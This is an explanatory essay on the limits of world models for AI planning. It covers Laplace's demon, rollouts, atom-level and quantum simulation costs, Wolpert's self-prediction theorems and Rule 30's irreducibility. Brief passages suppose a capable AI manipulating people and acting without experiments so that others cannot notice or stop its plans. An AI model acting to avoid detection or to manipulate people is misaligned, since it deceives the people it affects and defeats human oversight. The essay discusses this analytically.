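# Can an AI Plan by Simulating the Whole World? The Limits of World Models for Prediction

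## What a planner would ask of a simulation of the world

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intelligence that knows, at a single instant, every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and can work out what follows. For this intelligence, he wrote in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon. Laplace used it to illustrate a universe that runs on fixed laws, where a molecule of vapour moves as lawfully as a planet and the two look different only because of human ignorance. He thought people would always remain infinitely far from such an intelligence, and that they had come nearest to it in astronomy. His main example was Halley's comet. Alexis Clairaut calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb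 its path and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun near the start of April 1759, and Laplace counted its return as confirmation.

An AI system could, in principle, choose an action by simulating the world forward under each of its options and picking the one with the best outcome. How close would it have to come to the intelligence Laplace imagined to do this?

### The planning loop

A planner is a system that chooses actions by comparing their predicted consequences. It works in a loop: propose some actions, predict what each would lead to, take the most promising one, observe what actually happened, start again. The prediction step needs a rule for how things change:

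s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

Here s(t) is the state of the world at time t, meaning everything about it that affects what happens next. The action at that time is a(t), and the transition rule f maps the state and action to the next state. A world model supplies f or some approximation to it, so it predicts how a situation will change, usually given the actions taken in it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes the rule with probabilities, so that one state and one action can lead to several next states with different chances. Laplace's universe is the special case in which one next state has probability 1.

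Suppose a robot arm has to push a full cup of coffee across a table. The state is the positions and speeds of the arm, the cup and the coffee, and the actions are small pushes. Applying f once predicts the state a tenth of a second later. To predict further ahead, the planner feeds each predicted state back into f with the next action: s(1) = f(s(0), a(0)), then s(2) = f(s(1), a(1)), and so on. This chain of predictions is called a rollout, and its starting state, s(0), is called the initial conditions. The planner makes a rollout for each candidate sequence of pushes, scores each one on whether the cup reaches the far side without spilling, and carries out the sequence with the best score.

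Planning is in one respect more demanding than the prediction Laplace imagined, because a planner has to work out many possible futures, most of which will never happen, rather than only the actual one. With ten possible actions at each step and a plan ten steps long, there are ten billion sequences, so practical planners try only a small selection.

Any error in a predicted state carries into the next prediction, so a model can be good at single steps and poor at rollouts. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, therefore treats the two as separate levels of capability. The prediction horizon is the time after which a forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) puts the horizon for weather at about ten days and says that simulations beyond that do worse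 than historical climate data for the same place.

### Where the transition rule comes from

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thinking works this way. He hypothesized that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of outside reality and of its own possible actions, and can try alternatives on the model before acting. An engineer, for example, can test a bridge design in her head instead of building a bridge haphazardly and sending a train over it. Craik described three steps: translating outside events into symbols, working on the symbols, and translating the result back.

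Craik didn't think this was peculiar to minds. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys on levers that looked nothing like the sea, but it added together oscillations of different frequencies, and the sum rose and fell as the tide did. Craik held that such a model is worth having because it is cheaper, quicker or more convenient than the real thing. The designers of the liner Queen Mary, for example, tested a small hull in a tank instead of trying out their plans on full-sized liners. He also cautioned that a model must break down somewhere because it differs from what it imitates, which is still true of every system in this field.

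Kelvin's machine is a simulator whose pulleys encode known laws of the tides. Physics engines and orbit calculations are later simulators of the same kind. The alternative is to learn f from data by collecting records of states, actions and what followed, then having a computer adjust a model until its predictions match the records. Zhu connects the two approaches to older branches of engineering. Engineers can design a controller directly if they know the dynamics, but otherwise they must first identify the system from data or let an agent learn by trial and error. Around 1990, the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton introduced Dyna, a design that combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one loop.

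A written simulator covers only what somebody knew how to write down. A learned model can cover things for which nobody has usable equations, such as how a particular shirt crumples, but its accuracy on the training data does little to guarantee its accuracy in situations unlike that data.

The term "world model" is often used more broadly than this. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from World Labs, a company that builds 3D world generators, sorts systems called world models into renderers, which output images; simulators, which output states; and planners, which output actions. A renderer can produce a flawless aerial shot of a city that stops being coherent when someone tries to drive through it. Chu and colleagues separate the planner from the world model it uses, which is clearer, since a weather emulator is a world model even though it doesn't output actions.

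### What a full forward simulation would need

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, credit the demon with three abilities. It can find the true initial conditions, write down the true laws, and calculate any future state arbitrarily fast. For an engineer, the third ability raises two separate questions, how much computation the simulation takes and whether it finishes in time. So a full forward simulation needs the present state, the right laws and enough computation, and it must run faster than the world.

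**The present state.** An agent inside the world never sees the world's state directly. It gets only partial observations, which instruments round off and distort. *Scientific Uncertainty* (Bradley 2011) gives the example of a thermometer that shows 13.45 degrees when the air is at 13.452934. The difference is irrelevant for most purposes, but it matters in a system that magnifies small differences. The usual remedy is to run the model from a range of possible initial conditions and report probabilities instead of a single answer. Frigg and colleagues argue that these probabilities are still a sound basis for bets and policy if the laws in the model are exactly right.

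**The right laws.** They worry about what happens when the laws are slightly wrong. They imagine a fish pond whose population density, on a scale from 0 to 1, follows an equation, and a forecaster whose own equation is off by at most 0.005 in any single step. When both equations start from the same 1,024 points, the two sets of forecasts overlap fairly well after four weekly steps but hardly at all after eight. The forecaster ends up predicting that things are likely when they don't happen. This is a toy case with an equation chosen to be sensitive to small errors, and other philosophers of science deny that real weather forecasts face any such threat. But it does show that a small one-step error doesn't guarantee a good rollout.

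A planner needs enough computation to run the simulation. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, built with finite computational resources, because no human-made machine can replicate all the processing that nature does. Finer measurements and finer models both lengthen the calculation, which a planner must repeat for every rollout.

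**The simulation must run faster than the world.** If predicting Thursday's weather takes until Friday, as Bradley remarks, the forecast is useless. He borrows Jorge Luis Borges's story of a map as large as the empire it showed. Scientists could try out different scenarios on a perfect full-scale replica of the climate, but each trial would take as long as the climate does. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* proves that nobody can build a computer that correctly predicts, for every physical system, any aspect of its future before that future arrives. Computers can still easily predict some things ahead of time, such as eclipses and tides. Other processes may be computationally irreducible, which means there is no shortcut for predicting them.

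### The kettle and its molecules

A litre of water contains roughly 3 × 10²⁵ molecules. Nobody can measure their positions or follow their collisions, and yet anyone can predict when a kettle will boil. A two-kilowatt element warms a litre of water by about 0.48 degrees each second, so if T is the temperature and a(t) is 1 when the kettle is on and 0 when it is off,

T(t+1) = T(t) + 0.48 a(t)

Starting at 20 degrees, the water reaches 100 in a little under three minutes. The equation leaves out heat loss and no longer holds once the water boils, but within those limits it is a complete world model whose state is one number, the water's temperature.

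This is called coarse-graining, which means describing a system by fewer, larger-scale quantities and dropping the detail beneath them. It works here because temperature measures the average kinetic energy of the molecules, and individual differences largely cancel out in an average over so many. It also requires the next temperature to depend on the present temperature and the heating, and hardly at all on which molecule is where. If the discarded detail kept affecting the large-scale quantities, the one-number model would fail.

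Coarse quantities such as temperature are meaningful only at a large enough scale. Bradley asks the reader to imagine shrinking the region of interest to the size of an atom. The region is empty most of the time, but when a particle flies through, the average energy jumps from zero to some value and then drops back. Temperature has no meaning at that scale. Even in an ordinary volume of water, its millionth decimal place is meaningless because it fluctuates as particles come and go. A coarse forecast for a kettle therefore predicts different quantities from a molecular forecast, not the same quantities less precisely, and it can't predict where the first bubble will form.

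Not every system has a convenient description of this sort. Heninger and Johnson note that in some chaotic systems, the particular course of events is unpredictable, but the statistics are stable and can be forecast. In others, the statistics also change unpredictably, so even the averages can't be forecast.

### Three claims that people run together

People arguing about whether an AI could "simulate the world" tend to mix up three claims of very different strength: that a machine could simulate the world exactly, that it could make useful forecasts, and that a planner needs one or the other.

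Exact simulation faces a difficulty beyond the four requirements, because the predictor is part of the world it predicts. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves that no such predictor can be right about everything, without relying on chaos or quantum mechanics. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) has a version with a single yes-or-no question, which is in effect "Will you give any answer other than 'yes' to this question?" If the predictor answers yes, it is wrong. If it answers no, it has given an answer other than yes, so it is wrong again. Unlimited computing power doesn't help, and neither does a second predictor built to detect the problem, since one can put the question to the pair of them. The result concerns the predictor's own answer, so it casts no doubt on forecasts of comets, but it does rule out the literal reading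 of Laplace for any machine inside the universe.

Despite these limits, useful forecasts are still possible for some quantities in some systems, as the comet, the tide and the kettle show. Which quantities can be forecast, how far ahead, and with how much effort all vary greatly from one system to the next.

Whether a planner needs either is a separate question. A 2026 Mint article on world models observes that people take an umbrella or choose an earlier train without visualising every second of the day. A thermostat holds a room at a steady temperature without predicting anything, and some successful planning programs use models that leave out most of the world. However, *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof shows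 how to calculate an approximation of f from the actions the agent picks for different goals. The approximation improves as the agent gets better or its goals get more complex. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that act partly at random, though the model one can recover from them is worse.

That argument supports the claim that broad competence requires predictive knowledge, but it doesn't show that the knowledge extends down to molecules or that the agent runs rollouts when it decides. If a planner does run rollouts, the choice that is best inside an imperfect simulation can be a poor one outside it. Thompson and Smith's *Escape from model land* describes this problem for human decision-makers. A planner searching through thousands of rollouts may well choose the one whose outcome the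 model most overestimates.

Heninger and Johnson argue that on some tasks, even unlimited thinking would give a very capable AI little extra foresight. For example, if parts of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable, any machine would find it harder to manipulate a person precisely over the long term. They think people often assume instead that a superintelligence would have practically unbounded power, and that this assumption relies on Laplace's picture of a predictable world, in which enough intelligence should be able to master anything.

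However, limited foresight doesn't necessarily limit a planner's power. A driver doesn't need to predict the whole journey because she keeps looking at the road. Similarly, if a planner observes and replans every few moments, its forecasts need to hold only until the next correction. A short prediction horizon therefore hurts most when a plan must run for a long time without feedback, or when the first mistake is irreversible.

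## Simulating matter atom by atom, from a molecule to the Earth

The one-number model of the kettle works because it leaves out the individual molecules. Suppose a planner instead made its rollouts from the positions and velocities of atoms. Chemists and materials scientists have simulated small pieces of matter this way since the 1950s, using a method called molecular dynamics. Their record-setting simulations provide a basis for estimating how much computation it would take to simulate the whole world atom by atom.

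Molecular dynamics treats each atom as a particle that obeys Newton's laws. At every step, the program adds up the forces on each atom from its neighbours, calculates its acceleration, and updates its velocity and then its position. The forces come from a potential, a formula for how the energy of a group of atoms depends on their arrangement. Each step must be much shorter than the fastest atomic vibrations. A hydrogen atom bonded to a carbon atom, for example, vibrates once in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. *Multi-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2024) uses a step of 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, a femtosecond, so simulating one nanosecond takes a million steps.

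### The largest simulations so far

Chu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MD Simulation of Hundred-Billion-Metal-Atom Cascade Collision on Sunway Taihulight*, simulated 3 × 10¹³ atoms, which they believed was the world record. They were studying how a fast neutron knocks atoms out of place in a nuclear reactor's steel. That many iron atoms would fill a cube about seven micrometres wide, roughly the width of a red blood cell, and weigh three billionths of a gram. Atom-by-atom simulation suits this problem because such a collision ends within tens of trillionths of a second.

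Their potential is a fairly simple formula for metals. Many groups now use neural networks trained on quantum-mechanical calculations. These networks are more accurate but slower, so the record sizes are smaller. *Isothermal-Isobaric Molecular Dynamics with a Foundation Interatomic Potential in LAMMPS* (2026) lists a run with 20 billion carbon atoms and a 44-million-atom run that modelled the shell of HIV in water. *SMC-AI* (2026) cites a run with 50 billion atoms. For each run the first paper lists, researchers trained a potential for the one system they wanted to simulate. A planner that meets arbitrary matter would need a general potential, which covers molecules, metals and catalysts without retraining. Such potentials exist, but the one the first paper tests can handle only tens of thousands of atoms per supercomputer node.

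Some papers report far more atoms using different methods. *SMC-AI* reaches four trillion with a Monte Carlo simulation, which proposes random rearrangements and accepts or rejects them according to their energy. This finds likely arrangements without following how the atoms move. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026) reports a run on 708,600 blocks of reactor steel with two trillion atoms each, and aims to simulate years. A year contains 3 × 10²² femtoseconds, so any program that simulates a year has to skip the atoms' vibrations, which is a form of coarse-graining.

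Simulating a longer time is harder than simulating more atoms. A bigger computer can handle more atoms by giving each processor its own patch of material, but it can't start one time step until the previous one has finished. In *Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) used 12,000 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to speed up a neural-network simulation by a factor of about 32, to 149 nanoseconds of simulated time per day. At that speed, simulating a microsecond takes a week, a millisecond 18 years, and a second 18,000 years.

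### A whole bacterium

The most complete simulation of a living thing is of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that the J. Craig Venter Institute stripped to fewer than 500 genes. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated its whole cell cycle, in which it copies its DNA, doubles in size and divides, in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*. According to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026), they simulated 50 cells, using 15,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. Each 105-minute cycle took four to six days on two GPUs. The simulation therefore ran 55 to 80 times slower than the cell, so it fails the requirement that a forecast finish before the event.

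As Yates (2026) explains in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, the cell simulation averages the dynamics of individual molecules instead of following atoms. The length of the simulated cell cycle was still, on average, within two minutes of the real one. But this isn't a prediction from physics alone, because the team repeatedly checked and refined the model against experiments and used microscope images to constrain how the cell grows. The model also includes chance, so each simulated cell turns out differently. It predicts an average and a spread, for example in how the two daughter cells divide their parent's contents.

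In *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023) built a model of the same bacterium that was closer to atomic detail. Each bead in the model stands for four water molecules, or for up to four heavy atoms and their hydrogens. The 561 million beads, four-fifths of them water, represent more than six billion atoms. The team had a starting state but couldn't run the simulation, because the standard software had trouble with a system that large. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a later model, reduced to half the diameter and so about an eighth of the volume to make the computation more manageable.

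Even the starting state was partly guesswork. Biologists didn't know what 91 of the cell's genes do, or where in the cell 66 of its 452 kinds of protein are located. The model included only about 55% of the small molecules, because nobody had made bead versions of the rest. Specifying the initial conditions is therefore already difficult for the simplest cell anyone has, even though a laboratory can grow as many copies of it as researchers need.

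The full atomic version, with six billion atoms simulated for 105 minutes, would take about 4 × 10²⁸ atom-steps, where one atom-step means moving one atom forward by one step. *Wisevolve Potential Engine* (2026) reports more than 100 million atom-steps per second on a single GPU and claims to be the first to reach that speed with machine-learned potentials. At that speed, a million GPUs would need about 12 million years. The model that averages the molecules takes two GPUs less than a week, around 10¹⁴ times less GPU time.

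### From a bacterium to the Earth

The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. At 10¹⁵ steps per simulated second and, say, 100 arithmetic operations per atom and step, the cost of simulating one second is

10⁵⁰ × 10¹⁵ × 100 = 10⁶⁷ operations

The number of atoms follows from the Earth's mass and composition, and the step length follows from how fast atoms vibrate, so neither can be far off. The figure of 100 operations per atom per step is a deliberately low guess. In a test that Chu and colleagues ran on their metal, each atom had 56 neighbours within range, so 100 operations would allow fewer than two per neighbour. A large GPU can do tens of trillions of operations a second, so at 100 million atom-steps a second it may be doing several hundred thousand operations per atom-step. A realistic total could easily be a thousand times higher.

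The litre of water in the kettle has about 10²⁶ atoms. A billion GPUs at the speed above would need about 3 × 10¹⁶ years to simulate one second of it, whereas the kettle equation needs a single addition. The same GPUs would need 3 × 10⁴⁰ years to simulate one second of the Earth.

Better chips will bring these times down, so it is worth asking what the best possible chip could do. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961) that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

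E = kT ln 2

Here T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each operation erases one bit, 10⁶⁷ operations release 3 × 10⁴⁶ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so simulating one second of the Earth would take the Sun's entire output for about 2.4 trillion years, well over a hundred times the age of the universe. Today's GPUs use around 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation, which is billions of times more than E.

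### What physics forbids and what is only out of reach

Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for erasing information, not for computing, so it doesn't show that the laws of physics forbid the simulation. Charles Bennett, in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973), showed that a machine can do any computation in reversible steps, which erase nothing, if it uses more steps or more memory. Newton's laws work equally well backwards in time, and programmers have written molecular dynamics code in exact whole-number arithmetic that can retrace its path to the start. A reversible computer would in principle need no minimum energy per step. In practice, it has to run slowly to waste little heat, and it has to erase bits whenever it corrects an error. Cooling the computer to three degrees above absolute zero would cut the energy needed for erasure a hundredfold, to 24 billion years of sunlight.

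A different limit applies to reversible machines as well. Seth Lloyd derived it in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) from the fact that a quantum system's energy limits how fast it can change from one distinguishable state to another. A kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, even if all its mass were used as energy for computing. At that rate, 10⁶⁷ operations a second would take 2 × 10¹⁶ kilograms, which is about twice the mass of Phobos, the larger moon of Mars, and a tiny fraction of the Earth's mass.

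Memory is a tighter constraint than speed. Chu and colleagues' program stores 104 bytes, or 832 bits, for each atom. Even if a memory chip could store one bit on every atom, a record of the whole Earth would need a chip with more than 800 times as many atoms as the Earth. Lloyd's limit is again much looser. It allows about 10³¹ bits in a kilogram of matter that fills a litre, so the record would fit in about a twentieth of the Moon's mass. But the matter in Lloyd's computer is a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees, and nobody knows how to program it.

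Erasing 10⁶⁷ bits at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁴⁶ joules, and a computer that does 10⁶⁷ operations in a second can't be much lighter than Phobos. These physical limits don't rule out an approximate atomic simulation of the Earth, but it is so many powers of ten beyond any machine that anyone knows how to design that a planner shouldn't count on it.

### Exact quantum simulation is worse

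All of this treats atoms as small balls with definite positions, which is already an approximation. In quantum mechanics, a set of particles doesn't have one arrangement at a time. Its state assigns a number, called an amplitude, to every arrangement that the particles could have jointly. A particle with two possible states needs two amplitudes, two such particles need four, three need eight, and n need 2ⁿ. Fifty need about 10¹⁵, which at 16 bytes each fill 18 petabytes, more than the memory of most supercomputers. Three hundred need

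2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰

amplitudes, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. In the classical simulation, doubling the material roughly doubles the work. Here, adding one particle doubles it, so a computer a thousand times bigger gains only ten more particles.

A quantum computer would avoid much of this storage, because 300 two-state parts can hold the state of 300 particles directly. However, reading them out gives one arrangement at random rather than the whole list of amplitudes, so the user has to repeat the run to estimate averages.

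Chemists working on ordinary computers use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, replaces the joint state of all the electrons with their density at each point in space, so computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons. But the results are less accurate. The theory's simplest version puts the band gap of silicon, the energy an electron needs to carry current, at about 0.5 electronvolts, while the measured value is about 1.2. Neural-network potentials trained on such calculations reproduce their errors. Even approximate quantum calculations are slow. *Towards Electronic Structure-Based Ab-Initio Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2021) reports the first single time step for more than 100 million atoms in under an hour. At one femtosecond per hour, simulating one second would take about 110 billion years.

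Some quantum systems are still tractable. The 2ⁿ figure applies to storing an arbitrary state exactly, and many materials stay in states with a far shorter description. But a chemist doesn't always know in advance which approximation is safe for a new material.

### Simulating less of the Earth

A simulation would need far fewer than 10⁶⁷ operations if most of the atoms didn't matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made such an estimate in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), which asks whether a later civilisation could run simulations of its ancestors. He counted only the operations needed for human minds, because the simulation could model the environment roughly and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looked. He assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for a brain and 100 billion people living 50 years each, and gave a rough figure of 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations for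 the whole of human history. Those inputs actually multiply out to about 10³⁴ to 10³⁷, more than ten times as much. At Landauer's limit, with one bit per operation, even the highest of these figures would take only about as much energy as humanity now uses in half an hour. Simulating every atom of the Earth for one second would take about 10³⁰ times more.

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza reached the opposite conclusion in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025). He started from the maximum information that a body with the Earth's size and energy can contain, about 10⁷⁵ bits. Even at the temperature of deep space, encoding that many bits would take around 10⁵² joules, comparable to converting all the stars of a globular cluster, a ball of a hundred thousand stars or more, into energy. He found that even a coarser simulation of the Earth, with only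 enough detail to match what physicists see when high-energy neutrinos pass through it, would need an astronomically large amount of power.

The two estimates differ mainly because Vazza and Bostrom require different amounts of detail. Vazza wants a simulation that would hold up under any experiment its inhabitants might do, while Bostrom lets the simulator leave out details they wouldn't notice. A planner could leave out even more, since it has no inhabitants to convince and needs only the consequences of its own actions. But Bostrom's figure isn't an estimate of the computation needed to forecast real people. It assumes that a brain can be simulated with at most 10¹⁷ operations a second, which nobody has shown, and it doesn't cover copying the state of a particular living brain into the machine. A simulated history in which plausible people do plausible things could serve Bostrom's purpose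 and still be useless for predicting what real people will do next week.

### A simulator inside the thing it simulates

A computer that simulated the whole world exactly would have to store its own state as well as everything else's, using only some of the world's matter. *To MIRI-style folk, you can't simulate the universe from the beginning*, an informal post addressed to researchers who think like those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that Laplace's demon therefore can't fit inside its own universe. A commenter replied that a large enough future computer might reconstruct the smaller past, and that an AI could manage with probabilities anyway. For example, without knowing what your neighbour was thinking at noon yesterday, you can guess that he was more likely thinking about his own family than about yours. Only the point about probabilities helps a planner, which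 needs to predict the future, and relying on probabilities means giving up exactness.

Wolpert's theorems make the problem precise without relying on storage limits. He calls anything that observes, predicts or remembers an inference device. It has a setup, which includes the question it is asked, and a conclusion, which is its yes-or-no answer. A device can infer a fact about the world if, for every yes-or-no question about that fact, some setup guarantees the right answer. No device can infer everything, because none can correctly answer the question about its own answer described earlier.

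A second result is that two devices can't each predict the other infallibly, however fast they are, if anyone is free to question both. Suppose someone asks device A "Will B answer yes?" and, at the same time, asks device B "Will A answer no?" If A correctly says yes, then B says yes, which is wrong because A didn't say no. If A correctly says no, then B says no, which is wrong because A did say no. So A and B can't both be right. This would apply to two rival planners that each hoped to simulate the other perfectly.

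These theorems prove only that the device fails on at least one question. They do not rule out a predictor that is right about everything except a few questions about itself. A planner also avoids much of the difficulty because its own action is an input, a(t), to the transition rule. It computes what would happen if it took each action, and doesn't have to predict which one it will take. The difficulty returns when other people react to the planner's forecast, as they do in markets and elections.

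Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, goes further and argues that no agent can in general work out how far ahead its own predictions are reliable. The paper is a short preprint that only sketches a proof, and its claim concerns certainty across all starting points in arbitrary chaotic environments. A weather service can still estimate its prediction horizon by checking old forecasts against what happened.

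### Could simulation replace experiment?

An AI that could simulate any molecule or machine accurately enough wouldn't need a laboratory. This matters in debates about very capable AI because experiments take time, cost money and give others a chance to notice what the AI is doing, so a plan that works the first time without them is much harder to stop.

The technology writer Ramez Naam used chemistry to argue that such an AI would be less powerful than people expect. He pointed out that computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, yet computational chemistry is still hard because the amount of computation needed grows much faster than the size of the molecule. More intelligence or more hardware would therefore let the AI solve only slightly bigger problems.

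*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay that quotes Naam, replies that results about hard problems usually concern methods that must solve every instance exactly, including the worst. Real problems are often easier. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. No known method solves every large case quickly, yet mathematicians have found the shortest tour for one case with 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. An agent can also change the problem, as a warehouse owner does by painting lines on the floor for robots that navigate badly. *10 quick takes about AGI* applies the same reasoning to the claim that a plan fails if even one step is impossible to compute. The planner may find a regularity in its particular case, or a route that avoids the step.

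Protein folding, one of Naam's examples, shows both the strength and the limit of this reply. Simulating a chain of amino acids as it folds takes an enormous amount of computation. The AI system AlphaFold 2 instead predicts the final shape from the sequence, using patterns learned from structures that experimenters had already measured. Stevens and colleagues could use its predictions for nearly every protein in their bacterium. But the predictions covered only single proteins, so the team still needed structures from crystal experiments for the complexes that carry substances through the cell membrane.

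The comparison with the travelling salesman problem also makes approximation look safer than it is, because anyone can check the length of a tour by adding up the distances. For a new material, often the only way to find out how wrong an approximate answer is is to make the material and measure it. Commenters on *10 quick takes about AGI* raised a related worry, that the uncertainty from each approximation accumulates. A plan with ten independent steps, each 90% likely to work, succeeds about a third of the time. The author replied that the plan doesn't have to succeed on the first attempt. An AI may be able to run trials quickly and cheaply, and machine learning already reduces the number that drug and materials researchers need.

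A designer can also leave a margin for error by choosing parts whose behaviour is easy to calculate and making them stronger than the calculation requires. Engineers have always dealt with imperfect models this way, and it probably matters more than computing power. This approach works less well when the planner can't choose the parts, as with a living cell or somebody else's machine. It also doesn't supply missing facts. An exact solution of the quantum equations for pure silicon won't give the properties of a particular block whose impurities nobody has measured.

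The argument from complexity therefore doesn't establish a limit on what an AI could work out, but the reply to it doesn't guarantee that any given experiment is unnecessary. A more defensible claim is that good simulations change which experiments are worth doing. Zan Luthey-Schulten, who led the work on the simulated bacterium, told Yates that one run can give the results of hundreds of experiments. Her group could say so only after spending years, from 2018 onwards, building the model with measurements of the real cell.

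## Cellular automata and processes with no known shortcut

Nobody can simulate the Earth atom by atom because there are too many atoms. But a much smaller system can also be hard to predict, even when its rule fits on one line and a planner knows its starting state perfectly. The only known way to find its state at step one million may be to compute the 999,999 steps before it.

The clearest examples are cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update at once by the same local rule. In the simplest kind, the elementary cellular automaton, the grid is a single row and each cell is 0 (white) or 1 (black). A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule gives an output of 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight outputs as a binary number.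 Rule 30, for example, has the outputs 00011110, which is 30 in binary.

| Three cells now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle cell next, Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle cell next, Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle cell next, Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Rule 90 has a shortcut

Under Rule 90, a cell's next value is the exclusive-or of its two neighbours, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. With ⊕ for exclusive-or and x(i, t) for the value of cell i at step t,

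x(i, t+1) = x(i−1, t) ⊕ x(i+1, t)

Applying the rule twice gives

x(i, t+2) = x(i−2, t) ⊕ x(i, t) ⊕ x(i, t) ⊕ x(i+2, t) = x(i−2, t) ⊕ x(i+2, t)

The middle cell appears twice, and any value exclusive-or itself is 0, so it drops out. Two steps therefore work like one step with the neighbours twice as far away. The same argument gives a rule for four steps, then eight, and so on. After 2ᵏ steps, each cell is the exclusive-or of the starting values of the two cells 2ᵏ places to its left and right.

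A million is the sum of seven powers of two (524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072 + 65,536 + 16,384 + 512 + 64), so seven passes over the row give the same result as a million steps. The final value of a single cell depends on just 128 cells of the starting row, since each pass doubles the number of cells needed. Direct simulation would fill in about 10¹² cells to get the same answer.

### Rule 30 has none that anyone has found

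Rule 30 looks almost the same:

x(i, t+1) = x(i−1, t) ⊕ (x(i, t) OR x(i+1, t))

OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. Repeated terms no longer cancel in pairs, so the doubling trick fails. Starting from a single black cell, the first five rows are

```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

The pattern keeps some regularity on its left side, but the centre column (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and so on) looks random. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about that column.

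The first question is whether the centre column ever starts to repeat. It doesn't in the first billion steps. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns can both end up repeating. Her proof uses the fact that two adjacent columns determine the column to their left, which helps determine the next, and so on. If both repeated, every column further left would repeat with the same period. But columns far enough to the left stay white for longer than that period before the pattern reaches them, so they would have to stay white forever, and they don't. This argument doesn't work for one column alone. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that no column can settle on a single colour, but leaves open whether the centre column could end up alternating or repeating a longer cycle.

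The second question is whether black and white occur equally often in the long run. Wolfram counted 500,025,038 black cells in the first billion, which is about as close to half as one would expect from a billion coin tosses. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that a cell is black with probability exactly one half when coin tosses determine the starting row, but the proof does not cover the starting row with one black cell.

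The third question, which matters most for prediction, is whether finding the nth cell of the column takes at least on the order of n units of work. Running the rule directly takes about n², which leaves a lot of room for a faster method. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) gives formulas for the pattern's diagonals that take little computation to evaluate once they are known. Deriving the formulas is separate work, and they can get long. The full description has 105 terms for the 20th diagonal and 64,939 for the 44th. The paper gives no lower bound on the work needed for the centre column. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) sets a minimum size for one very simple kind of shortcut. A machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the binary digits of n, starting with the last, and outputs the nth cell would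 need at least 8,191 states.

As of September 2026, nobody had proved that Rule 30 lacks a shortcut. As a reason for caution, Wolfram notes that until the 1990s mathematicians assumed that finding the nth digit of π required computing all the earlier digits, but in 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a way to skip them. Mathematicians are now also solving open problems unusually fast. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reported in November that mathematicians using AI had solved hundreds of long-standing ones since September.

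### Wolfram's claim and what is proved

Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, called a process computationally irreducible if no method finds its outcome faster than running it step by step. He argued that a shortcut requires the predictor to do more sophisticated computations than the system it predicts. A computer is a physical system, so if another physical system can do everything a computer can, no computer can, in general, predict it faster than it runs. He also suggested that such systems are common in nature, and that most questions in physics may have no quick answer.

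This combines a mathematical claim about universal computers with a conjecture about nature. Wolfram was fairly open about this, writing that most random-looking automata are "expected" to be irreducible. Existing proofs cover particular systems, of which Rule 110 is the best studied.

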